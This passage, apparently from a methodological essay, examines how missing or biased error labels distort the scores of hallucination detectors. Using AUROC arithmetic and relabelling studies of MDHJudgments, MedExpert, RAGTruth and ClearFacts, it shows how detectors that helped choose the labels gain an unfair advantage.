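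When errors are rare, labelling correct items as errors lowers AUROC far more than missing real errors does. In a benchmark like *HalluPeer*, with 20 hallucinations in 1,161 reviews, losing the labels on ten of the 20 would lower an AUROC of 0.90 by less than 0.004. Adding error labels to ten correct reviews, chosen at random, would lower it to 0.77, because a third of the reviews labelled as errors would then be correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for labels that flip at random in both directions with probability p: observed AUROC = (1 − 2p) × AUROC + p. According to the more general formula in the 2015 paper on corrupted labels, this is right when errors and correct items are equally common. When errors are rare, AUROC falls much further than the 2025 formula predicts.

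In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) state the result about the order of classifiers as a proposition. If one classifier has a higher expected AUROC than another when unlabelled items are treated as negatives, it also has a higher true AUROC. This relies on the assumption that each positive is equally likely to be labelled.

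This result also holds only in expectation, and a benchmark has only one set of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that random label errors, if not averaged out, act like errors tied to particular items and can favour one method by luck. They found that when a single LLM judge supplied the labels, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04. Random gaps make this worse by shrinking the differences an evaluator is trying to detect. In the example where half the items were errors, a true difference of 0.10 shrank to 0.07.

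Attempts to recover true precision also assume that errors go missing at random. If the labelled errors are a random sample, observed recall is correct on average, and Jain and colleagues show that precision equals recall times the share of items that are errors, divided by the share of items flagged. For detector A this gives 0.833 × 0.2 / 0.12, or 1.39. Precision cannot exceed 1, so A's labels must be far from a random sample. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, make the same assumption to bound a classifier's false positives, and acknowledge that a biased choice of examples to label violates it. They also warn that counting every unlabelled item as negative can lead a researcher to pick the wrong model.

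AUROC also ranks A and B in the wrong order on the 120 labels that A helped to choose. For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of correct items left unflagged. The true values are 0.738 for A and 0.785 for B, but on those labels they are 0.905 and 0.759. B's score matches the formula's prediction, but A's should have been 0.716.

### When subtle errors are the ones without labels

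Missing labels can be unevenly distributed even if no detector was used in the labelling. Some errors are obvious, but even a careful reader can miss others, like the chatbot's line about ulcerative colitis. If annotators tend to miss the subtle errors, the labels favour detectors that miss them too.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle, and that two new detectors, X and Y, give each item a score. X ranks an obvious error above a correct item 95% of the time, but ranks a subtle error above a correct item only 60% of the time. For Y, the rates are 80% for obvious errors and 90% for subtle ones. Their true AUROCs are the averages of these rates, 0.775 for X and 0.850 for Y. The calculation also depends on how each detector ranks obvious errors against subtle ones. Suppose that X scores the obvious error higher 92% of the time and Y does so 33% of the time, which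 is consistent with the other figures.

Now let the annotators label 90 of the obvious errors and 30 of the subtle ones. Coverage is 60%, as before.

| Labelled errors | AUROC of X | AUROC of Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| 120, a random sample | 0.750 | 0.818 |
| 20, a random sample | 0.724 | 0.786 |
| 90 obvious and 30 subtle | 0.853 | 0.786 |

A random tenth of the labels still ranks Y ahead on average, but with only 20 labelled errors, chance could easily reverse the ranking in any one benchmark. The uneven 120 labels rank X ahead, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct this. They also give X a higher AUROC than complete labels would, whereas randomly missing labels can't raise AUROC on average for a detector that is better than guessing.

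The missing labels hurt Y in two ways. Three quarters of the labelled errors are now obvious ones, which X detects better, and this alone would put X ahead by 0.863 to 0.825. In addition, 70 subtle errors are labelled as correct, so Y is penalized for giving them high scores. This lowers Y's result by another 0.039 and X's by only 0.009. Removing the unlabelled errors from the benchmark would fix only the second problem, so X would still wrongly rank first. To get the right order, an evaluator would have to label them as errors and keep them in the benchmark.

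A less severe lapse by the annotators can still erase the difference between the two detectors. Both score about 0.80 when annotators label 75% of the obvious errors and 45% of the subtle ones.

According to Santilli and colleagues, a detector's AUROC comes out too high if the wrong answers labeled correct in the reference tend to be ones the detector also scores as likely correct, and too low if they tend to be ones it scores as likely wrong. This happens when a property of the text affects both the labels and the scores. They study answer length, but how subtle the error is would have the same kind of effect. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the effect on a ranking grows with the share of items that have distorted labels, and with the difference between how well a method ranks those items and how well it ranks the rest.

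Annotators probably do miss subtle errors more often, though this is an empirical question. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* says that a subtle hallucination in a long document may elude "even the most vigilant annotators", and expects the resulting noise to be systematic rather than random. However, its experiments used noisy labels to train detectors, so the harm those labels did doesn't show how much such noise would distort a ranking.

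Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that no general guarantee for AUROC is possible when the chance of a wrong label can vary freely from item to item. But they prove one for this kind of noise, where wrong labels are most common on the items that are hardest to classify, given some further conditions. The closer a scorer comes to the best possible AUROC on the noisy labels, the closer it must be to the best possible on clean ones. In the example, a perfect detector would get about 0.95 on the uneven labels and would still rank first. The guarantee does not settle which of two imperfect detectors, such as X and Y, is better.

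## A medical reference built by adjudicating disagreements

Detectors A, B, X and Y are hypothetical examples used for the arithmetic. Cecil and Freedman provide a real case with MDHJudgments, a medical dataset. One detector helped choose which items to review, while 18 later runs had no part in that choice.

The dataset has 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. A language model drafted the questions, and a researcher picked the realistic ones. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of the responses, some with an added instruction to be brief or to give medical evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140, using a prompt designed to make it include a factual error, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make errors in ordinary use.

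Six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals did the first round of annotation. They rated each response as a whole on a three-point scale, then checked it section by section for false claims and for anything that misstated how certain, risky or urgent a matter was. The researchers and students had to find at least one source per response, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

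These annotators seldom reported errors and rarely agreed on the ones they did report. They disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections with claims, and unanimously reported an error in only six. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that allows the number of annotators to vary, was 0.15.

The ratings of whole responses were also a weak guide to errors. Their correlation with the share of sections eventually labeled as containing an error was only −0.39. When a response had one or two sections and all of them turned out to contain errors, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

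### The judge and the disputed sections

The GPT-5 judge read one section at a time, with some surrounding context, and returned a short reason and a yes-or-no answer. It was told in its prompt that factual errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one, so the setup was not designed to collect as many candidate errors as possible. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudicators.

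| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only the judge found an error | 389 |
| The chatbot's prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found it | 35 |
| Annotators found an error and the judge did not | 8 |

The judge had flagged 592 of the 834: the 389 that only it found, and 203 of the 402 on which annotators had split.

Two groups recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific reviewed the whole pool. The 21 general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, judged from their own knowledge, while the 156 fact checkers, paid $30 an hour, had to look for a published source. Reviewers in both groups could label a section a major error, a minor error or correct, or say that they needed to do research. They also read the comments that the annotators and the judge had left, without knowing which came from a model.

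The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and none in 120, and disagreed with one another on 22. The fact checkers found errors in 596 and none in 172, and disagreed on 66. The overlooked errors weren't all trivial, since the experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments.

### How the reference changes the judge's score

Cecil and Freedman built three references. The first contains only the 1,339 unanimous sections. The second adds the medical experts' verdicts, and the third adds the fact checkers' verdicts instead. Both exclude any section on which two adjudicators of the same kind disagreed.

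| What is scored | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judge | Unanimous annotators | 2% | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5 judge | With medical experts | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5 judge | With fact checkers | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Individual annotators | With medical experts | 87% | 21% | 33% |
| Individual annotators | With fact checkers | 75% | 20% | 31% |

The judge's output is the same in the first three rows. Someone who had only the first reference would reasonably throw the judge away.

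Part of the jump from 2% to 90% comes from a change in which sections count. The unanimous reference leaves out the 402 sections on which annotators split, which contain many of the errors. A leave-out-uniques calculation from the published counts removes this effect. If the adjudicators had reviewed everything except the 389 sections that only the judge had flagged, and those had kept the label "correct", at most 208 of the judge's roughly 597 flags would count as true errors (up to 203 in the pool, plus the five that matched a unanimous error label). Its precision would be at most 35%.

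The 90% is a fair estimate of precision if the adjudicators were right, because they reviewed every flag that the annotators hadn't already unanimously confirmed. This means c(D) is 1 in the coverage formulas. The recall estimates are less certain because any error that no annotator or judge flagged is missing from the total. The judge's 71% and the annotators' 21% are therefore upper limits.

Recall against the medical experts' verdicts was low in all three groups of annotators: 37% for the AI researchers, 22% for the students and 12% for the medical professionals. The groups read different sections, so their recall isn't directly comparable, but Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have relied more on memory.

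The annotators' narrower guidelines probably explain only some of the low recall. The guidelines left out citations and missing information, which drew comments in 21% and 22%, respectively, of the sections that the experts confirmed as errors. But 21% to 29% of annotators' comments, depending on the group, were about citations, compared with 16% of the judge's, so annotators evidently reported bad references anyway.

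### Eighteen runs that did not contribute

To see how a new detector would fare, Cecil and Freedman ran the judge's prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They scored the new runs against the existing references without adjudicating any of the new flags. The table gives the median of each set of nine runs.

| | Precision, medical experts | Recall, medical experts | Precision, fact checkers | Recall, fact checkers |
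|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contributing run | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

All 18 runs still have far higher recall than an individual annotator, but on the medical experts' reference their precision is now below the annotators' 87%. The contributing run had previously exceeded that figure.

Some apparent false alarms in these runs fall on sections that an adjudicator had cleared. Others fall on sections that no adjudicator saw. These may be real errors, but the scores can't show how many are. Cecil and Freedman think at least some are, given how many of the original judge's flags the adjudicators upheld.

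The new GPT-5 runs use the same model and prompt as the old one and differ only through random sampling, so there is no obvious reason for them to be worse. Luck is unlikely to explain their lower measured precision, which varied only between 81% and 83% across the nine runs. If their true precision is 90%, like the old run's, then their c(D) is 0.82/0.90, or 0.91, and about one in eleven of their correct flags has no label. The same formulas predict that recall should shrink by the same factor, and it shrank by a similar one, 0.94. With the fact checkers, the two factors are 0.90 and 0.93. On this reasoning, 8 of the 18 percentage points of apparent false alarms are unlabelled errors. This assumes that OpenAI hadn't changed the model between runs and that adjudicators would have treated the new flags like the old ones, so the new flags would need to be adjudicated to confirm the estimate.

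Cecil and Freedman warn that GPT-5's higher recall may be an artifact. A new GPT-5 run tends to flag the sections that the old one flagged, and adjudicators have already reviewed those. No Gemini run contributed to the pool, so errors that only Gemini detects have no label, and Gemini gets no credit for finding them.

This probably doesn't account for the whole gap. For every 100 labelled errors in the medical experts' reference, a new GPT-5 run raises about 82 flags and a Gemini run about 71. If 90% of GPT-5's flags are right, it finds about 74 errors, which is more than Gemini would find even if all its flags were right. However, the reference can't establish the size of GPT-5's lead.

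The eight-point loss applies to a near-copy of the contributing detector, and even the Gemini runs used the same prompt. A detector that works quite differently, for example by searching for sources or comparing several sampled answers, could lose much more. The leave-out-uniques figure of 35% gives some idea of how badly such a detector could score, since GPT-5 would have scored roughly that against a pool filled only by the human annotators.

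### How well the adjudicators agree

Two medical experts judged the same section in 114 cases. Both found an error in 90, neither did in 2, and they disagreed in 22. They agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha is 0.05, barely above chance.

This is because the experts called nearly everything in the pool an error. An expert found an error 89% of the time when the other had found one and 85% of the time when the other had not, so knowing one verdict hardly helps to predict the other. The fact checkers did slightly better, with 67% agreement over 203 sections and an alpha of about 0.15.

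Only one expert judged each of the other 720 sections. If experts disagree on those as often as on the 114, a second expert would have disagreed with the first on about 140 of them. The reference keeps these sections, although it drops those on which experts are known to disagree.

This also affects how to read the judge's precision of 90%. An adjudicator who finds errors in 85% of the pool will give almost any contributing detector a high precision. A better test is whether the adjudicators found errors more often in the sections that the judge had flagged than in the ones it had passed. For the medical experts, the rates were 90% and 71%. For the fact checkers, they were 87% and 48%. Both groups' verdicts do track the judge's, then, and the fact checkers' much more closely. (The sections it passed were far from a random sample, since an annotator had flagged most of them.)

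Experts and fact checkers agreed 73% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.18. In one disagreement, a chatbot had said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact checker searched the websites of major hospitals, didn't find these among the symptoms, and judged the claim a fabrication. The medical expert judged it correct because they are possible complications for some people. Fact checkers who rely on searching for sources can easily mistake an omission from patient information for evidence of an error.

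Adjudicators can also agree on a label while disagreeing about the facts. A chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calories, and the judge objected that this was too high. Both adjudicators marked the section as a major error. The fact checker cited a children's hospital document with a figure of 30–50% extra calories for many teenagers, but the medical expert wrote that many children do need two or three times the usual intake. The section had other mistakes, such as presenting a drink marketed for people with diabetes as a product for cystic fibrosis, so the label may well be right. But a detector that objected only to the calorie figure would get full credit for an objection that the medical expert rejected.

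Low agreement among medical experts is common in other studies too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate chatbot responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. When experts disagree this much, the results depend heavily on how an evaluator combines their verdicts. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

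### Verdicts that changed after the comments

The comments were meant to help adjudicators, who might otherwise have missed the same subtle errors as the annotators. They clearly helped in some cases, such as the one about ulcerative colitis. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could also mislead adjudicators.

Before considering the comments, the medical experts gave a verdict of error in 65% of their judgments and no error in 22%, and said they needed to do research in 12%. Afterwards, they gave a verdict of error in 85%. Nearly a quarter of the final error verdicts therefore came only after the comments.

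The wording of the form probably contributed to this. An expert who had found no error, or who needed to do research, got a second question that began "Assuming the comments are correct". Many experts would answer yes to that without being convinced that the comments *were* correct. And experts who had already found an error didn't get the question, so this step could add errors but not remove them. (They could go back and change an earlier answer.)

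The undecided cases are the most worrying. Experts started with "needs research" in more than a hundred judgments and concluded in all but two of them that there was an error, although the task required no research. The fact checkers started with "needs research" in 35% of their judgments. After looking for a source, they concluded that the section was correct in nearly a quarter of those cases. The two groups may have been unsure about different sections, but the contrast suggests that some experts deferred to the comment.

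The comments came before the error verdict in roughly 190 judgments, which could have inflated the judge's score. The experts upheld about 530 of the judge's 592 flags. Even if all 190 judgments concerned those flags and all were wrong, its precision would still be about 57%, far above 2%. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the published counts use the adjudicators' final answers, and some experts may have revised their first answer after reading the comments. The judge's precision was also 90% on the reference from the fact checkers, who had to look for evidence, and this offers some reassurance.

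Other experiments suggest that the risk is real. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, showed them a model's answer with its sources, and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Still, the GPT-5 judge gave a specific and plausible reason with each flag, which could have had a similar effect.

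*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) examines what happens when a model is evaluated on labels it influenced. In the study, 410 crowdworkers sorted quotes from community discussions into themes, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions shifted the labels considerably, and language models scored significantly higher on the labels made with this help. Themes are more subjective than medical facts, so the effect may be weaker for hallucinations. But the GPT-5 judge was in the same position, since adjudicators read its comments before settling the labels it was scored on.

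One precaution is to record a verdict before showing any model output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels attributes of speakers in several languages, did this to keep the first judgments independent. The model still helped catch omissions, such as an Italian remark about food not looking vegetarian that annotators had missed. Cecil and Freedman also asked for a first judgment, so scoring the judge against those answers alone would be a useful check, although it would discard the cases in which a comment rightly changed an expert's mind.

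### The MedExpert check

The missing labels could be peculiar to MDHJudgments, so Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on a dataset built by other researchers. For *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had clinicians annotate 540 chatbot responses about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Most responses had only one annotator. Cecil and Freedman ran their judge on the dataset and gave medical experts 124 sections where the judge's labels differed from the published ones.

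In 65 of these sections, the judge had found an error where the dataset recorded none, and the experts agreed with the judge in 51 (78%). In the other 59, the dataset recorded an error that the judge had passed, and the experts agreed with the dataset in 32 (54%), so the judge missed real errors here too. The experts rejected the other 27 error labels. One of these had been applied because a pregnancy scan can't detect every abnormality, but the chatbot had never claimed that it could.

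The coverage formulas assume that every error label is right, but many of MedExpert's seem to be wrong. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians review all 225 sentences that the dataset marked as factually wrong. The clinicians kept the error label for only 86. They cleared 63, treated 37 as cases of missing information, and decided that the original annotations on the other 39 were only general comments. They could see the votes and reasoning of six language models as they worked, so their verdicts may have the same weakness as those of the MDHJudgments adjudicators, though here they may be biased toward clearing a sentence.

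The two reviews also defined "error" differently. Huang and colleagues did not count an omission as a factual error. Cecil and Freedman took a broader view than MedExpert's annotators, who were concerned with factual errors that might cause clinical harm. Some of the 51 upheld findings arguably fall outside that purpose, such as one about how to categorise cheese in advice on diet in pregnancy. Another was that patients don't usually have their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, which the adjudicator confirmed as a minor error. Others could matter to a patient, such as a response that described mild bleeding after amniocentesis as normal, which the adjudicator called a major error. Cecil and Freedman don't count the findings of each kind, and they ask readers not to treat the 78% as an audit of MedExpert under its own definition of error.

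Even so, the upheld findings suggest that unlabeled errors may partly explain a poor result on the dataset. On the full MedExpert labels, a pipeline that retrieved medical evidence and used GPT-5.4 to check each claim against it had a recall of 17% and an F1 of 8%, which implies a precision of about 6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the low precision to imbalance, since only 224 sentences are labeled as errors and 9,950 are not. But their clinicians reviewed only the sentences that already had an error label. If the other 9,950 include errors like the one about bleeding, some of the pipeline's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

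## What re-annotation of existing benchmarks uncovered

The MedExpert check covered only 124 sections. Other researchers have relabelled much larger parts of published benchmarks, and two groups have worked on RAGTruth. It is named after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes an answer from documents retrieved by a search.

In 2024, Cheng Niu and colleagues published RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 responses from a range of models. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarised news stories, or described businesses listed on Yelp. Human annotators marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support. Their task included subtle errors from the start, since they sorted these spans into four types, which *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident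 baseless information and subtle baseless information.

The annotation looks careful, but annotators can also agree because they both overlooked the same error. According to a summary by Cobus Greyling, two annotators labelled each answer, and a third reviewed those on which they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two agreed.

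Researchers still rely on the original labels. *CORTEX* (2026) calls RAGTruth the only public RAG benchmark whose human-marked spans are fine enough to score a detector word by word. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses these spans to score a new detector. *LEMON* (2026) keeps them, adds answers from three more models, and uses a language model to mark spans in the new answers.

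### From 86 spans to 865

RAGTruth++, released by Blue Guardrails as *ragtruth-plus-plus*, provides new labels for 408 answers from the question-answering and summarisation parts of RAGTruth's test set. The original annotators marked 86 spans in these answers as hallucinated, while the new annotators marked 865. If the new labels are right and complete, the old ones covered about 10% of the errors.

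Annotators can raise the span count without finding anything new by splitting long spans into shorter ones. That can't explain most of this increase, though, because they would have had to split each of the 86 spans into ten.

It matters who or what proposed the new spans. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe the method as "independent dual-annotator review", which suggests that two people worked separately but leaves open whether a model first suggested places to look. If one did, that model is a contributing detector. Blue Guardrails offers its own detector, which it compares with six others in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. That detector's scores on RAGTruth++ would be hard to interpret without knowing whether it had any part in the labelling.

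### RAGTruth-Enhance

Yu and colleagues wanted better labels for the whole test set, including the Yelp descriptions that RAGTruth++ leaves out. Their version, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 2,675 answers. Here a model clearly did help choose what people reviewed.

1. An LLM "auditor" judged every answer, and the original label stayed in place wherever the two matched.
2. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed the 1,546 answers on which the auditor and the label differed.
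3. They settled their own disagreements by discussion. Fewer than 0.5% of the reviewed answers remained in dispute.

Yu and colleagues don't name the auditor or say whether it flagged specific spans or only whole answers. Either way, its output determined which answers were reviewed again, as the GPT-5 judge's output largely did for MDHJudgments.

The reviewers found at least one error in each of 676 answers where the original annotators had marked nothing. Re-annotation raised the number of answers with an error to 1.68 times the original figure, and the number of spans to 3.1 times. Hallucination rates based on the old labels are therefore probably too low. These include the rates that *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives for the question-answering part, which are 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

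Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by kind.

| Kind of error | Added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (39%) | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another. The answer calls it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group. |
| Numbers or logic | 900 (25%) | The source has 100 people ill, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 crew. The answer has 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
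| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | The source discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine and what it would have to prove. The answer states that it cannot show financial harm. |
| Prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The source names a plaintiff as Joe Doe. The answer has John Doe. |
| Other | 366 (10%) | |

Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of answers the auditor picked out and the number whose labels changed. This is puzzling because, taken literally, it means the reviewers found something to change in every answer they looked at. By comparison, the medical experts who reviewed the GPT-5 judge's flags rejected about one in ten. Perhaps the auditor compared spans so closely that some adjustment was always justified, or perhaps one of the two figures is a mistake. Otherwise, the reviewers relied heavily on the auditor.

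The other 1,129 answers kept their labels. Yu and colleagues inspected a random 70 of these and found over 98% of the labels accurate, so at most one was wrong. This is good evidence that the auditor didn't miss hundreds of wrong labels, at least by the reviewers' own standard. But one error in 70 is statistically compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%, or more than 80 answers.

### Detector scores on the new labels

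RT4CHART is also the name of the detector that Yu and colleagues propose. It splits an answer into claims, has a language model (GPT-4o mini by default) check each claim against overlapping chunks of the source, and then checks the claim again against the whole source. It flags an answer if it finds even one bad claim. Yu and colleagues compared the detector with four others on both sets of new labels.

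| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall | F1 | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

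RT4CHART, the detector that scores best on RAGTruth-Enhance, comes from the team that made the benchmark. The team chose the auditor, reviewed its findings and decided what counted as an error, and any of these choices could favour a detector built on the same idea of faithfulness. RT4CHART also leads on RAGTruth++, which is somewhat reassuring because another group labelled that benchmark.

The paper does not report these detectors' scores on the original labels, but its published figures give a lower bound on the effect of relabelling. With a recall of 0.920 and a precision of 0.781, RT4CHART flags about 1.18 answers for every one that RAGTruth-Enhance labels as hallucinated, and so nearly two for every one that the original annotators labelled as hallucinated. Even if it caught every hallucinated answer in the original labels, its precision on those labels would be about one half and its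 F1 at most 0.67. Relabelling therefore accounts for at least 0.17 of its F1 of 0.845.

Under the new labels, a detector can also get a much higher F1 score by flagging freely. About 35% of the answers in the test set had an error under the old labels. Multiplying by 1.68 gives about 59% under the new ones. A detector that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.52 before and 0.74 now, more than Vectara's 0.724. RT4CHART's 0.845 is well above that, but the other four detectors' F1 scores are weak evidence of whether they can tell good answers from bad ones. Their precision is more informative. For example, 89% of the answers Vectara flags do contain an error.

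LettuceDetect is at a particular disadvantage because its developers trained it on RAGTruth, and a detector trained on incomplete labels learns to accept whatever the annotators accepted. On RAGTruth-Enhance, LettuceDetect flags nearly the same number of answers as the original annotators did, so its low recall probably reflects their standard as much as its ability.

The two relabellings also rank models differently. Yu and colleagues reran RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 as the checker instead of GPT-4o mini. GLM-4.7 had the higher F1 on RAGTruth++ (0.887 against 0.776) but the lower F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance (0.795 against 0.845). GLM-4.7 flags more answers, which helps its score when the reference marks more errors.

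Some of the difference might come from the Yelp descriptions, which are only in RAGTruth-Enhance. But RT4CHART's precision was also lower and its recall higher on that set's questions (0.74 and 0.89) and summaries (0.67 and 0.83) than on RAGTruth++, which has only those two tasks. We would expect this if the RAGTruth++ annotators had marked errors that the RAGTruth-Enhance reviewers did not. They may have read more closely or used a stricter standard, but we can't tell which from the scores.

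### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from before and after relabelling. It studies fact verifiers, which decide whether a document supports a statement, just as a faithfulness detector does for a single claim. The 1,749 examples came from 14 benchmarks, including RAGTruth, and were balanced between supported and unsupported statements. A language model had already removed statements that nobody could verify out of context, such as one beginning with an unexplained "this".

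They then narrowed the examples down to a number that people could read.

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) each gave a verdict and their reasons. About 60% of the examples dropped out here because all four agreed with the label.
2. Three LLM judges, all running on GPT-4o mini, assessed the models' reasoning. One checked that it covered every part of the statement, another that the verdict followed from it, and the third that each step was sound. Only examples that satisfied all three went forward, which left 344.
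3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 with the model's reasoning beside it. They answered separately whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

If neither reader saw anything debatable, the example counted as mislabelled when both accepted the reasoning (117 examples) and as a model error when both rejected it (68 examples). The remaining 159 counted as ambiguous. The readers had initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out slips. Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels, moved the 159 ambiguous examples into a separate dataset called GrayFacts, and called what was left ClearFacts.

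Most corrections went in the opposite direction from those in RAGTruth. Unsupported statements fell from 873 to 693, while supported ones rose by about 20 even though ambiguous cases were removed, so well over half of the 117 mislabelled statements must have changed from unsupported to supported. In the examples from one news-summary benchmark, unsupported statements fell from 47 to 21. So the original annotators had often marked errors that weren't there, as MedExpert's seem to have done, and the coverage formulas don't describe this data.

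Re-annotation barely changed the label counts for the 100 RAGTruth statements. The number labeled supported stayed at 50, while the number labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 43, with seven set aside as ambiguous. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in errors, but the filter for unverifiable statements may well have removed the vague claims that a strict annotator would mark. In a separate trial, the filter rejected 85 of 100 RAGTruth statements, compared with 6 of 100 from the benchmark it affected least.

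### Why MiniCheck fell from second to fifth

Seo and colleagues scored nine verifiers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The table shows the top six.

| Verifier | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
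| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically for fact verification, while the others are general-purpose models. Its score rose by 7.8 points, compared with 12.7 for o1. The top models' scores had been close enough for changes to 16% of the examples to alter their ranking.

Seo and colleagues left the four models that took part in the first step out of the ranking to avoid bias. If GPT-4o, one of the four, disagreed with a wrong label, its disagreement could get the label corrected, and its answer would then count as right. If it agreed with a wrong label, its answer still counted as right unless one of the other three objected. A verifier outside the group couldn't prompt corrections, so its correct objections counted only if one of the four shared them.

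Leaving out the four selecting models removes the most direct advantage, but probably not all of it. OpenAI made o1 and two of the selectors, and the general-purpose models in the ranking all used the same instructions as the selectors, so they are likely to flag the same labels as wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since the two Qwen models gained about 12 points each and aren't closely related to any selector. But MiniCheck differs from the selectors in both size and training, and if it alone had correctly flagged a label, no human would have reviewed that label.

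GrayFacts shows the effect of selection more plainly. Scored against the original labels of these 159 examples, MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 got 9.4, both worse than guessing. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. But the selection steps alone would produce low scores, because an example entered GrayFacts only if a capable model contradicted its label persuasively. Models whose judgments resemble that model's will contradict the label too. MiniCheck matched the original labels on some of these examples and lost credit for them when they were removed. Whether it deserved that credit is unclear, since two people who studied the examples could not settle on an answer.

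Errors that all four models share with the labels stay hidden. Suppose an annotator overlooked an unsupported detail, and each model would overlook it 30% of the time. If the models' lapses were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the detail is plausible enough to mislead language models in general, all four could miss it together up to 30% of the time. When that happens, the example drops out at the first step and keeps its wrong label. A wrong label could also survive the second step, where about 350 examples with at least one dissenting model dropped out because a judge found fault with the reasoning.

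Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain among the examples they didn't inspect, though preliminary experiments suggested there were few. They also warn against applying their 16% figure to the full benchmarks, since they had filtered and balanced the examples first.

### Judges that reject most of the clean answers

RAGTruth-Enhance and ClearFacts both used disagreement between models and labels to choose which examples people should review. Without that review, the number of disagreements can't be treated as a count of the errors missing from the labels, as a study of how to repair bad answers illustrates.

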